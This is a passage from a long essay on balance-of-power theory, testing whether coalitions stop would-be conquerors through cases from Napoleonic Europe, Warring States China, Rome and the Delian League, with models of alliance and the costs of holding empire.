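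The four outcomes leave out alliances. A tribe too weak to resist alone might be strong enough with its neighbours, and then it wouldn't have to copy the aggressor as closely. Allies still need armies, so Schmookler is right that they can't ignore power altogether. But they can share the burden, and each may be able to keep more of its own way of life.

A defender can copy an aggressor's guns and tax system without adopting its aims. In Schmookler's example, Japan's aims did change. It industrialised in the nineteenth century after watching European powers divide up much of Asia, then built an empire of its own. But adopting a tax system doesn't make a state want its neighbour's land, and other states have built large armies without seeking conquests.

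Schmookler himself noted that conquest may change little when the two societies are already alike. It has the greatest effect when the winner owes its victory to a major cultural difference.

### Survival and influence

The political scientist Matthew Rendall makes a narrower claim, which is easier to reconcile with the many peaceful states that still exist. In *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022), he argues that competition between states doesn't strongly select for states that want security. Few states die nowadays, and states with all sorts of foreign policies survive. It is harder to become and remain a great power, and an appetite for expansion often helps with that.

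Rendall compares Sweden with Prussia. Sweden stopped competing as a great power and had three fairly quiet centuries. Prussia kept expanding and became the core of a powerful Germany, which twice tried to dominate Europe and ended up divided. Sweden is the better model for a state that wants to be safe, but Prussia affected other states more. The great powers of any period will therefore tend to be states with expansionist beliefs and institutions, even if most states are contented.

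A defending coalition needs strong members, but by Rendall's argument they are less likely than weak ones to have limited aims. So some of the allies who could stop a conqueror may have ambitions of their own, as Stalin did in 1939.

Rendall thinks that states' behaviour depends on politicians' competition for power at home as well as on competition between states. Most people value what they have more than what they might gain, and in a democracy they fund the wars and die in them, so voters tend to favour leaders who seek security. A state with such leaders gives up some chances to expand, but it may be productive enough to make up for this. Rendall cites the Cold War, when the Soviet Union competed harder than the Western democracies but from a smaller economic base.

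His evidence is mostly examples, and some fit better than others. He acknowledges that the United States used less of its strength than it could have until the 1940s, although it had become a great power by the end of the nineteenth century. By then it had already expanded across a continent, but its economic growth may explain its rise at least as well as its desire for influence abroad.

Levine and Modica's work gives mixed support to the idea that contented societies lose out. In their 2013 paper, conflict favours institutions that maximise state power, even though these institutions tax people more than is good for them. But in *Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica, 2022), the less warlike societies can prevail.

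In the later model, each of the two societies has a commercial elite, which makes a payment, and a military elite, which collects it. Suppose the payment on each society's land is 1 in an *extractive* society, where the military elite is in charge, and 0.2 in an *inclusive* one, where the commercial elite is in charge. A military elite that conquers the other society raises its income from 1 to 2. A commercial elite in charge at home pays 0.2 whether or not it conquers its neighbour, so it gains nothing from conquest, but it would have to pay 1 if someone conquered it. The commercial elite's payoffs are almost exactly those of a limited-aim actor.

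Extractive societies have the advantage when the two types fight each other. What we see most of the time nevertheless depends on outsiders and on *fortifications*, which let a small force hold off a large one:

| Outsiders | Fortifications | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong or weak | One extractive society rules both |
| Strong | Strong | Two independent extractive societies |
| Strong | Weak | Two independent inclusive societies |

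The last row depends on what happens after one inclusive society conquers another. The occupied society's commercial elite has a lot to gain from revolt, but the occupier's commercial elite loses nothing if the revolt succeeds, so it does little to stop it. Strong fortifications could still hold the territory, but without them the occupation soon collapses and there are two inclusive societies again. Levine and Modica think cannon led to this outcome in Europe by making walls less useful.

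Inclusive societies last in this model only if the payment is low enough to give their commercial elites a strong reason to resist conquest. They also need strong outsiders to keep an extractive neighbour from taking over. Limited aims can therefore survive centuries of conflict, but only under some conditions. The groups in the model care only about the present period, so this result doesn't depend on the foresight that protected the defenders in Niou and Ordeshook's theory.

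### What it costs to hold an empire

The models so far have usually assumed that a conquered province adds its full strength to the conqueror, but real conquerors have to garrison it, govern it and supply the armies beyond it. Levine and Modica say that their 2017 model doesn't fit wars over very large areas, and give the French and German invasions of Russia as examples. Both armies won early victories and then outran their supplies.

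The historian Paul Kennedy used the term "imperial overstretch" in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) for the danger that a state's commitments will outgrow the economy that pays for them. A large empire has longer borders to guard, and its officials and generals are harder to supervise. It also has to be ready for every revolt, because although most fail, one can be enough to start a collapse. Levine and Modica give the example of a mutiny in Wuhan in October 1911. Similar revolts had failed for a decade, but this one brought down the Chinese empire in less than a year.

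Conquest can still pay. The political scientist Peter Liberman studied modern industrial countries under occupation in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) and found that a ruthless occupier could extract a great deal from them. During the Second World War, Germany took a large share of what France and the Low Countries produced, and spent much less than that on controlling them. The cost of holding an empire depends partly on how much violence the conqueror will use and on whether the conquered can expect help.

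Suppose the stronger side wins every war, and a conqueror with a strength of 20 faces 19 states with a strength of 10 each. Every conquest adds 10 to the conqueror's strength, but holding the first province takes 1 unit of strength, holding the second takes 2, and so on.

| Conquests so far | Conqueror's strength if provinces cost nothing to hold | Strength after holding costs | Combined strength of the remaining states |
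|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 190 |
| 5 | 70 | 55 | 140 |
| 9 | 110 | 65 | 100 |
| 13 | 150 | 59 | 60 |
| 14 | 160 | 55 | 50 |
| 19 | 210 | 20 | 0 |

A ruler that wanted only military strength would stop after nine or ten conquests, because further provinces would take at least as much strength to hold as they added. A would-be conqueror wants the land itself, so it continues. It becomes stronger than all the remaining states combined after fourteen conquests, instead of the nine it would need if holding provinces took no strength, so the remaining states have five more chances to unite and stop it.

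If the other states never unite, the conqueror still wins, despite the strength that conquest uses up. It has 29 units when it reaches the last state, which has 10. It then controls the whole world but has only 20 units to spare, the same strength it started with. A revolt in three provinces at once could raise 30 units against it.

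## What happened to Europe's would-be conquerors?

Since the fall of the western Roman Empire, no state has controlled all of Europe, although several have come close enough to frighten the rest. Writers from Hume to Waltz relied heavily on this record to describe the balance of power, so the theory should fit Europe better than anywhere else. But many European states may have survived for reasons other than coalitions, so we have to look at who joined the coalitions, who stayed away, and what else hindered the conquerors.

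### Do coalitions form against the strongest power?

Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, report that the European great powers systematically balanced against a leading land power when it was close to dominating the continent, but not when it was weaker.

Free riding could explain the difference, because leaving the fighting to others is safer when the strongest state is only a little ahead. The difference could also arise because defenders learn a state's aims as it expands. A state that has nearly dominated Europe has usually attacked several neighbours on the way, so the others have less reason to doubt its aims.

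*Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) finds that over the last five centuries, coalitions formed much less often against the leading sea power than against leading land powers. Coalitions also became fewer and smaller as power at sea became more concentrated, and states allied with the leading sea power more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

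If they are right, coalitions respond more to threats to territory than to strength itself. To Austria or Prussia, nineteenth-century Britain was close to a limited-aim actor, because it had the strongest navy in the world but did not want to take their territory. People in India, where Britain conquered much territory, had good reason to see it differently.

But a leading sea power is also hard to attack and often rich enough to pay its allies, so other states might accept its strength even if they feared its aims. They have also sometimes fought it together. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic were all at war with Britain during the American War of Independence.

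Counting coalitions doesn't show whether they worked, because a coalition that includes half of the threatened states and loses in three months still counts. France defeated several of that kind.

### Charles V and Louis XIV

Prospect's *The 500 year war* reviews a book by the historian Brendan Simms that traces the struggle over a single dominant power in Europe from Charles V through Napoleon to Hitler and Stalin. By 1519 Charles, a Habsburg, had inherited Spain, the Low Countries, Austria and much of Italy, and the German princes had elected him Holy Roman Emperor. Most of this came to him through marriages and deaths, so there was no victim his rivals could defend to stop him.

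France, which had Habsburg land on almost every side, led the resistance. Charles captured its king, Francis I, at Pavia in 1525 and made him promise to give up Burgundy. Once free, Francis broke the promise and formed a league with the pope, Venice, Florence and Milan. England, until then Charles's ally, switched to the French side. The league failed, but France later got help from the Ottoman Empire and from Protestant princes in Germany. Charles gave up his thrones in 1555 and 1556 and divided his lands between his son and his brother.

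Historians disagree about whether Charles V wanted to rule Europe. His chancellor, Mercurino Gattinara, urged him towards universal monarchy, but Charles spent much of his reign defending what he had inherited. He may have been an actor who cared only about his own share, but whose share was so large that his neighbours couldn't feel safe.

Louis XIV of France, who ruled in person from 1661 to 1715, was better at dividing his enemies. He attacked the Dutch Republic in 1672 with England as a paid ally. By 1674 England had left the war, and Austria, Spain and Brandenburg were helping the Dutch. Louis then offered to return the land the Dutch had lost. In 1678 they accepted and made peace separately from their allies, and Spain had to give France the province of Franche-Comté to get peace.

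In the 1680s Louis XIV took towns along his eastern border one at a time, often on the basis of old legal claims, while Austria was busy fighting the Ottomans. This stopped working in 1688, when a large coalition began a nine-year war against him. Another coalition formed after his grandson inherited the Spanish throne in 1700. Britain left it early in return for Gibraltar, Minorca and trading rights. Britain also had a reason that fits the theory better, since Austria's candidate for the Spanish throne had become Holy Roman Emperor in 1711 and a complete victory might have rebuilt the empire of Charles V.

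### How France beat five coalitions

Historians usually count seven coalitions against France between 1792 and 1815. Napoleon took power in 1799, during the second. Europe's four other great powers did not all fight France at once until August 1813.

| Years | Great powers fighting France | Great powers staying out or siding with France | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1792–97 | Britain, Austria, Prussia | Russia | Prussia and then Austria make peace |
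| 1798–1802 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Prussia | Russia withdraws, Austria and then Britain make peace |
| 1805 | Britain, Austria, Russia | Prussia | Austria makes peace |
| 1806–07 | Britain, Prussia, Russia | Austria | Russia and Prussia make peace |
| 1809 | Britain, Austria | Prussia, Russia | Austria makes peace |
| 1813–14 | Britain, Austria, Prussia, Russia | None | Napoleon gives up the throne |
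| 1815 | Britain, Austria, Prussia, Russia | None | Napoleon gives up the throne again |

The first coalition suffered from the greed of its own members. In 1793, while Austria and Prussia were fighting France, Prussia and Russia each took a large piece of Poland and left Austria out. In 1794 Prussia accepted a British subsidy but did little fighting, free riding on its allies. In April 1795 it made a separate peace and accepted French control of the land west of the Rhine, bribed by a secret French promise of compensation elsewhere in Germany. It stayed neutral for the next eleven years.

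Austria held out until 1797, when Napoleon, then a general, marched his army from Italy towards Vienna. Austria gave up Belgium and Lombardy and received most of the Republic of Venice, a neutral state that Napoleon had just overthrown. Austria had a use for Venice, which an actor with limited aims would not have had.

In 1799 Austrian and Russian armies drove the French out of most of Italy. The two governments then quarrelled over what to do with it, and Tsar Paul of Russia withdrew after a defeat in Switzerland. Wagner's model predicts such quarrels between attackers dividing up a victim, but here they broke up a defending coalition as soon as it began to win. Austria fought on as the only great power opposing France on land, lost at Marengo and Hohenlinden in 1800, and made peace a few weeks later.

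Britain signed a peace treaty with France in 1802 that lasted fourteen months. In that time Napoleon annexed Piedmont, in northern Italy, and imposed a settlement on Switzerland under threat of invasion. Neither step was worth a European war by itself, but together they convinced Britain that he would keep expanding.

Prussia made the most damaging mistake in 1805, when it first passed the buck to the states fighting France and then bandwagoned with France. Britain, Austria and Russia were already at war with France, and in November Prussia agreed to join them if Napoleon rejected its offer to mediate. Its envoy reached Napoleon's headquarters but let him delay the talks. On 2 December Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz. The envoy then signed an alliance with France, and Prussia took Hanover, which belonged to the British king.

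The next year Prussia learned that Napoleon had offered Hanover back to Britain. Prussia could have fought him alongside Austria and Russia in 1805, but when it went to war in October 1806 it had only Saxony beside it, because the Russians were still far away and Austria was recovering from its defeat. Napoleon's forces broke the Prussian army in one day, at Jena and Auerstedt.

Russia and Prussia promised each other in April 1807 that neither would make a separate peace. In June Napoleon beat the Russians at Friedland, and within days Tsar Alexander agreed to a truce. In the treaties signed at Tilsit in July, Russia became France's ally and Prussia lost about half its territory. Austria went to war with France again in 1809, when much of the French army was in Spain. Prussia stayed neutral, Russia was formally on the French side, and Austria lost at Wagram.

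### What Napoleon's partners received

Napoleon rewarded states that helped him, often with someone else's land. These four cases show how long the rewards lasted:

| Partner | What it gained or expected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Spain, allied from 1796 | A share of Portugal, promised in 1807 | Napoleon used the troops he sent through Spain to take its throne in 1808 |
| Bavaria, allied from 1805 | Tyrol, taken from Austria, and the rank of kingdom | It lost most of the 30,000 men it sent to Russia, then changed sides in 1813 |
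| Prussia, allied in early 1806 | Hanover | Napoleon offered Hanover to Britain, and Prussia lost half its land in the war that followed |
| Russia, allied from 1807 | A free hand to take Finland from Sweden | Napoleon invaded it in 1812 |

Spain is the clearest case of a commitment problem. It had been France's ally for more than ten years and had lost much of its fleet fighting alongside France at Trafalgar, but Napoleon took advantage of having troops inside the country to seize it. Bavaria did better because Napoleon needed its soldiers and it was too small to threaten him. It also left the French alliance in time, when Austria promised it could remain a sovereign kingdom.

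Every government in Europe could see these results. By 1812 a promise from Napoleon was worth much less than it had been in 1795.

### Why the coalition of 1813 held

Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812 with the largest army yet assembled in Europe. About half his soldiers came from outside France. Prussia sent about 20,000 men and Austria about 30,000, although Austria privately told the Russians it would not fight hard. By December Napoleon had lost most of the army. The Prussian commander made a truce with the Russians without asking his king, and in February 1813 Prussia allied itself with Russia.

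This was still not enough to stop Napoleon, who raised a new army of about 200,000 men over the winter and beat the Russians and Prussians twice in May 1813. Austria, which now had to choose a side, offered peace terms that would have taken part of his empire but left him much of it. He refused, and Austria entered the war against him in August. In October the allies brought well over 300,000 men against his roughly 200,000 at Leipzig and drove him out of Germany.

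The defenders had also become better at fighting together. In the summer of 1813 they agreed to avoid battle with Napoleon and attack his marshals instead, so that no ally would suffer a crushing defeat and be tempted to make peace. Prussia had copied French methods of raising and leading large armies. Britain paid much of the cost of the wars, and its subsidies to allies rose from £9.5 million in 1793–1802 to £23.25 million in 1803–12, according to *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (Whiteneck 2001). Britain had also kept an army in Spain and Portugal since 1808, which helped answer the old complaint that it left others to fight and die.

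The coalition nearly split in February 1814. Napoleon won several small battles in France, and Austria, which feared Russian power almost as much as French, began to think about a truce. In March the four allies signed the Treaty of Chaumont. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to negotiate separately with France. Britain promised £5 million for the year, to be shared equally by the other three. The alliance was to last twenty years, and each member would send 60,000 men if France attacked another.

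These terms addressed the weaknesses that had ruined the earlier coalitions. The ban on separate talks made it harder for Napoleon to strike a deal with one ally. Fixed numbers of troops made free riding easy to see, and the subsidy made taking part less expensive. Because the terms ran for twenty years, a loyal ally could expect help if France recovered. But Russia and Prussia had also promised in 1807 not to make a separate peace, and that promise had lasted about two months. The four governments could keep their promise of 1814 partly because they were winning, and Napoleon abdicated within five weeks.

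A better test came the next year. The allies had quarrelled so badly over Poland and Saxony that in January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France against Russia and Prussia. Napoleon returned to Paris in March, found a copy, and sent it to Alexander to turn him against his partners, but Alexander stayed in the coalition. All four powers renewed their promises to supply 150,000 men each, and the armies of Britain, Prussia and several smaller allies beat Napoleon at Waterloo in June before the Russians and Austrians could arrive.

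### Did most states balance at all?

The American historian Paul Schroeder thought Europe's record counted against Waltz. In a 1994 article covering about three centuries, he argued that threatened states had usually done something other than balance. Many *hid*, staying neutral or otherwise trying to keep out of danger. Some tried to *transcend* the problem by appealing to international law or building new institutions, as small German states did when Austria and Prussia quarrelled in 1785. Others joined the stronger side.

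His examples include several from the struggle with Louis XIV. The Dutch negotiated with France for part of the Spanish Netherlands when they might have opposed France. Austria cared more about expanding into Ottoman land. Even William III of England, Louis's best-known enemy, made a deal with him to divide the Spanish inheritance.

In *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995), the political scientists Colin and Miriam Elman conceded that Schroeder had given good evidence that states do not generally balance, and that this was a problem for Waltz. But they thought he had misjudged neo-realism, the broader school to which Waltz belongs. A weak state that hides, they argued, is still responding to danger in its own interest. Waltz had also expected some failures to balance, including buck-passing. The Elmans thought scholars should keep Waltz's theory until they had a better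 one, and meanwhile work out when it applies.

Schroeder answered that his critics had saved neo-realism by making it fit everything. If the theory is confirmed equally well whether a state fights France, hides from it or joins it, no event could count against the theory. He seems to be right, at least for the question here, because defenders can't use a theory that fits every outcome to predict whether their neighbours will come to help.

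Realists also reply that the outcome Waltz predicted still happened. *Bandwagoning for Profit* quotes his 1988 remark that in international politics "success leads to failure", because excessive power provokes opposition. Louis and Napoleon both fit this pattern, and neither conquered Europe. Schroeder had already objected that a valid theory must explain how an outcome came about as well as predict it. The outcome was also a success only in that no one took everything. Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing Poland in 1795, and Venice lost its independence in 1797. When Napoleon helped to reorganise Germany in 1803, more than a hundred small states vanished, and Prussia, Bavaria and others took their land.

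Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo argued in 1996 that Napoleon's enemies were more than strong enough to stop him but failed to combine because he used both threats and rewards. Whiteneck replies that these states mostly made peace because they had lost. He lists ten occasions on which a state left a British-led coalition, and attributes eight of them to defeat, invasion or the threat of it. In his view, a country that signs a treaty after the enemy has destroyed its army has not chosen to bandwagon.

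He also gives how many years each state was at war with France between 1792 and 1815. Britain fought for 22 years, Russia for 13.5, Austria for 13, Spain and Portugal for 10 each, and Prussia for 8. It is hard to describe Austria as hiding, since it went back to war four times after making peace.

Whiteneck's list covers states that left a coalition but omits those that never joined one. Prussia had not been beaten when it stayed out of the fighting in 1799 and in the autumn of 1805, and its army might have changed the result. When it made peace in 1795, it had suffered setbacks but no disaster on the scale of Jena, and it was promised land. Many of the later defeats that Whiteneck blames for states leaving happened because another great power had stayed out.

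To explain why states came back, Whiteneck uses a simple game between France and a continental power such as Austria. France chooses whether to offer a reward or threaten punishment, and Austria chooses whether to join a coalition. Austria's payoffs, from 1 for the worst outcome to 4 for the best, depend on whether Britain is actively leading the coalition:

| Britain's role | Austria's choice | If France offers a reward | If France threatens |
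|---|---|---|---|
| Not active | Stays out | 3 | 2 |
| Not active | Joins | 4 | 1 |
| Active | Stays out | 3 | 1 |
| Active | Joins | 2 | 4 |

France prefers threats to rewards, whatever Austria does. Austria therefore stays out when Britain is inactive (for a payoff of 2 rather than 1) and joins when Britain sends money, ships and troops (4 rather than 1). Whiteneck chose the payoffs to fit the history, so the game illustrates his view but doesn't test it. He doesn't point out that, on these payoffs, Austria would stay out even with Britain active if France offered a credible reward (3 rather than 2). In the game, then, France's preference for threats helps hold the coalition together.

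### Alliances from 1871 to 1914

In their 1989 book, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose applied their theory to the great-power alliances and crises of 1871 to 1914. This is harder than explaining why nobody conquered Europe, because the theory has to explain which states allied and how they settled their disputes.

Germany beat France in 1871 and took Alsace and part of Lorraine. Its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, then tried to keep France from finding allies. He allied Germany with Austria-Hungary in 1879 and with Italy in 1882, and made agreements with Russia. His successors let the last Russian agreement lapse in 1890. Within four years Russia had allied with France, and Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. All six great powers survived until the First World War.

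Their survival agrees with the theory if all six were essential, meaning that each could turn some losing coalition into a winning one. To check this, we need a measure of strength, and the answer can depend on which one we use. Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* gives these figures for 1880:

| Country | Share of world manufacturing | Soldiers and sailors |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.9% | 367,000 |
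| Germany | 8.5% | 426,000 |
| France | 7.8% | 543,000 |
| Russia | 7.6% | 791,000 |
| Austria-Hungary | 4.4% | 246,000 |
| Italy | 2.5% | 216,000 |

If strength is measured by manufacturing, the six countries have 53.7 points in total, and a winning coalition needs more than 26.85. Adding Italy's 2.5 points never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so Italy is inessential and the others could safely have divided it. If strength is measured by men under arms, Italy is essential, because Russia and Britain together have just under half the total and Italy can take them past it. By manufacturing in 1913, all six are essential, because Germany and Russia together have less than half and adding any other country, even Italy, would give them more than half.

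So the period can support the theory or count against it, depending on the index. The great powers' survival is also weak evidence because none of them made a serious attempt to destroy another between 1871 and 1914. The war that began in 1914 did end Austria-Hungary, though its own peoples broke it up as defeat approached. A theory in which each state is a single actor can't represent a state breaking up from within.

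### The Channel, Russia and the conquerors' own mistakes

Napoleon never got an army across the English Channel. From 1803 to 1805 he kept a large force near Boulogne to invade Britain, but he couldn't win control of the sea long enough to use it. Britain was therefore the one enemy he could not force to make peace, and it could always pay for the next coalition. Without the Channel, his opponents might have had no undefeated power to rebuild a coalition around after 1807.

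The Channel also weakened coalitions. Whiteneck points out that Britain could not land an army large enough to face the main French forces alone, so its allies had to do most of the fighting on land, and Britain could do little to save them from a quick defeat. The sea was also not Britain's only protection. In August 1805 Napoleon marched his invasion army from Boulogne to Germany because Austria and Russia were preparing to attack.

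The long advance into Russia in 1812 did more damage to Napoleon's army than the winter that is usually blamed for the disaster. A chart by the French engineer Charles Joseph Minard shows 422,000 men entering Russia in June and 100,000 reaching Moscow in September. Napoleon had left some of the missing men behind to guard his flanks and supplies. Hunger, disease, desertion and battle accounted for most of the others before the first hard frost. The Russians made the advance longer by retreating.

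The wider war, as well as geography, helped Russia win in 1812. Almost no allied troops fought on Russian soil, but more than 200,000 French troops were in Spain at the time, fighting the Spanish, the Portuguese and the British.

The events of 1813 help to separate the effects of distance from those of the coalition. Distance destroyed one French army, but within six months Napoleon had another that could beat Russia and Prussia together. He could not beat Russia, Prussia and Austria together with British money behind them. The loss of the first army made this coalition possible, since neither Prussia nor Austria would have dared to change sides while that army existed. The coalition then kept him from recovering. If he had kept the first army, or if the coalition had not formed, he would probably have remained master of much of Europe. Hitler met the same two obstacles as Napoleon, the Channel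 in 1940 and the depth of Russia in 1941.

Napoleon's own decisions also mattered. In 1808 he made an enemy of Spain, then his ally, by seizing its throne. In November 1813, after Leipzig, Austria's foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, let him know that he could have peace if France kept to its "natural frontiers" on the Rhine, the Alps and the Pyrenees. This would have left him Belgium and the Rhineland, more than any French king had held. Britain disliked the offer, and Austria would have had little reason to go on fighting if he had accepted it at once. He gave an evasive answer, and by the time he agreed in December, the allies were demanding harsher terms.

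## When did one power take everything?

In ancient China, a king of Qin conquered his six remaining rivals between 230 and 221 BC and took the title of First Emperor. Napoleon controlled much of Europe for a few years and then lost it. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui compares China from 656 to 221 BC with Europe from 1495 to 1815 and asks why two similar contests ended in opposite ways.

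For the first three centuries of the Chinese period she studies, every would-be conqueror failed. The southern state of Chu pushed north, and alliances led by Qi in 656 BC and by Jin in 632 BC stopped it. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 BC, overextended itself, and fell to its neighbour Yue in 473 BC. Wei attacked Zhao and later Han in the mid-fourth century BC, and Qi intervened and defeated it both times. Someone who studied this record in 340 BC could reasonably have concluded that bids for domination provoke the resistance that defeats them. Waltz cited the era as evidence that states behave alike wherever they compete freely.

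### How Qin split the alliances against it

Qin, in the far west, was weaker than the other great powers until the middle of the fourth century BC. It then reformed its government and army and began to attack much more often. By Hui's count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers between 656 and 357 BC, and 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BC.

From the 330s BC, some diplomats urged the other states to form "vertical" alliances against Qin, so called because their members lay roughly in a line from north to south. Qin answered with "horizontal" agreements, which linked it to one eastern state at a time. Qin fought 51 wars, and the other states responded by forming an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three beat Qin but did it no lasting damage.

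The other six states responded weakly partly because they were greedy. They fought each other in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting someone else. Zhao built a strong cavalry after 307 BC and used it to conquer a smaller neighbour, Zhongshan, while Qin was taking land from others. So Qin's success is better evidence about coalitions of greedy states than about defenders who want only their own land.

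For a long time it was also unclear which state was the main threat. Qi was the leading power after 341 BC, and Qin didn't catch up with it until 288 BC. In 284 BC an alliance that Qin had encouraged crushed Qi. Balancing had worked against Qi, but it had also ruined one of the few states that could have led a coalition against Qin.

Qin exploited these rivalries with offers it didn't intend to keep. In 312 BC, the two strongest states, Chu and Qi, were allies. Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to break the alliance. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. Chu's king attacked twice in revenge and lost both times, without help from Qi. In 279 BC, Qin asked Zhao for peace so that it could invade Chu safely. Zhao agreed. Qin took the western half of Chu, and in 262 BC it attacked Zhao.

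Zhao held out for two years under a capable commander. Qin then bribed officials at Zhao's court to have him dismissed, and Zhao suffered a catastrophic defeat in 260 BC. The ancient historian Sima Qian put Zhao's dead above 400,000, a figure that modern historians doubt. By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states together could no longer match it.

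In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, the defenders have nearly lost by this point. Yet in 247 BC an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and Wei's king dismissed him. The alliance dissolved, and no effective one replaced it.

By then, both choices open to a threatened state looked bad. The philosopher Han Fei, who lived through these years, wrote that states that submitted to Qin lost their land piece by piece, and those that rescued weak neighbours exhausted themselves until they were beaten too.

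### Reform, massacre and the final wars

Qin had copied most of its reforms from earlier powers, especially Wei, but it applied them more thoroughly. It removed nobles from the administration and appointed officials by merit. Its officials governed through prefectures, counties, townships and villages, and could reach individual households. The state gave land to every registered man, then taxed him heavily and conscripted him. Soldiers who won received land, honours and servants, while those who deserted or surrendered faced torture or death.

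Qin also adopted a policy of attacking "not only territory but also people", killing defeated soldiers in large numbers so that their states couldn't recover. Unlike Austria, which could keep returning to war with France, Qin's victims rarely had enough men to fight again.

Qin made distance less of an obstacle by taking nearby land first and using it as a base for the next campaign. In 236 BC it switched to rapid conquest, after its minister Li Si had warned the king that the other states might recover and form another alliance if Qin moved slowly. Qin sent bribes along with its armies, and each state fought alone.

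| State | Year it fell | How it had already been weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Han | 230 BC | Lost its best troops in 293 BC and shrank to the size of one prefecture |
| Zhao | 228 BC | Lost the war of 262–257 BC and about half its land |
| Wei | 225 BC | Lost its best troops in 293 BC and shrank to the size of one prefecture |
| Chu | 223 BC | Lost its western half in 279 BC |
| Yan | 222 BC | Weak and remote for most of the period |
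| Qi | 221 BC | Lost to an alliance in 284 BC and then kept out of the others' wars |

Qi comes closest to a defender that accepted a separate peace. According to Sima Qian, its last king went more than forty years without being attacked and then surrendered without a fight. A ruler who cared only about his own reign would have thought the peace a good bargain until the final year of that reign.

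The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, after heavy taxes, forced labour and new frontier wars drove its subjects to revolt. But the Han dynasty that followed kept much of Qin's administration and rebuilt the empire. None of the six states Qin had conquered permanently regained its independence.

### Why nobody combined against Rome

Rome controlled most of Italy by 264 BC, when it began the first of three wars with Carthage, the strongest power in the western Mediterranean. Three kingdoms that had succeeded Alexander's empire held most of the eastern Mediterranean: Macedon, the Seleucid kingdom in Asia and Ptolemaic Egypt. Together with Carthage they might have stopped Rome, and they had some warning. In 217 BC, according to Polybius, a Greek politician named Agelaus told the king of Macedon that whichever side won the war in the west would not be satisfied with Italy and Sicily.

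The king, Philip V, did ally with the Carthaginian general Hannibal in 215 BC, but he never landed an army in Italy. Rome's fleet blocked his crossing, and Rome recruited the Aetolian League, a federation in central Greece, to fight him closer to home. Rome promised the League any cities the two captured together and asked only for the movable plunder. Philip made peace in 205 BC, four years before Carthage surrendered.

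Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king Antiochus III also saw an opportunity when a child inherited the Egyptian throne, and they reportedly agreed to divide Egypt's overseas possessions. Alarmed, Rhodes and Pergamon, two smaller Greek states, appealed to Rome. They were balancing against Philip rather than Rome because he was nearer and seemed more dangerous. Rome defeated Philip in 197 BC with Aetolian help, then defeated Antiochus with Philip's help.

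Rome's aims were hard to read. It withdrew its army from Greece in 194 BC after announcing that the Greeks were free, as a state with limited aims would have done. Historians still argue over whether Rome wanted an empire from early on or acquired one while responding to threats and appeals. Rome abolished the Macedonian monarchy in 168 BC and destroyed Carthage in 146 BC. It took Egypt, the last of the three kingdoms, in 30 BC.

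A coalition would have faced an unusually resilient enemy. Polybius thought Rome and its Italian allies could call on more than 700,000 men in 225 BC. Rome fought on even after Hannibal destroyed a Roman army of tens of thousands at Cannae in 216 BC and several of Rome's allies deserted, including Syracuse. Syracuse's ruler Hiero, who had helped Carthage in order to keep Rome in check, had died, and his grandson joined Carthage openly. Rome captured the city in 212 BC.

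### When the coalition's leader becomes the conqueror

Rhodes and Pergamon asked one great power to protect them from another, and eventually lost their freedom of action to their protector. States can also lose that freedom to the strongest member of their own alliance. In 478 BC, after the Greeks had driven back a Persian invasion, Athens and many cities around the Aegean formed the Delian League to continue the war. Members contributed ships or paid money into a common treasury on the island of Delos.

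Most allies came to prefer paying, because they didn't want to serve far from home. Athens used the money to build and man its own fleet. When Naxos tried to leave the league around 470 BC, Athens besieged it and forced it back in, and did the same to Thasos a few years later. In 454 BC the treasury moved to Athens. The historian Thucydides blamed the allies for their own position, since they had paid for the fleet that kept them obedient and had no experience of war when they revolted.

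Sharing costs can stop free riding, as the contest between ten defenders and a conqueror showed, but here it also left one member with nearly all the weapons. The allies of 1814 avoided this because each kept a large army of its own.

Envoys from Mytilene, one of the last members of the Delian League with its own fleet, told the Spartans in 428 BC that Athens had subdued its weaker allies first and left the strong ones until they had nobody to combine with. In Thucydides' version of the speech, they admitted that Mytilene had helped Athens do it. Sparta finally defeated Athens in 404 BC with ships paid for by Persia, the empire the league had formed to fight.

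### How often does one power dominate?

Qin and Rome show that domination is possible, but two famous empires don't establish how common it is. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests the theory outside modern Europe, using eight new case studies that cover more than 2,000 years. It concludes that the results fit no theory in which systems of states tend towards balance.

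The full studies are in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth. They cover Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, Rome (in two chapters), ancient India, Warring States China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. The editors counted alliances, reform and copying a rival's methods as balancing. Even with this broad definition, they report that their cases ended in hegemony "over and over again".

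The book also counts how many decades different systems spent with one, two or more leading powers. A short review on a personal blog, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), reports that balancing played a role "only about half of the time". The figure is second-hand and doesn't separate failed attempts to balance from successful ones. If it is roughly right, balance is not a law of history, but it doesn't follow that conquerors usually win.

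Another count, *The Power Configuration Sequence*, covers eight centuries of what its author calls the "Central world system", centred on the ancient Near East. Systems with several great powers and those with only one were both common, and extreme forms were absent. So a state could be the only great power for a long time without absorbing the others.

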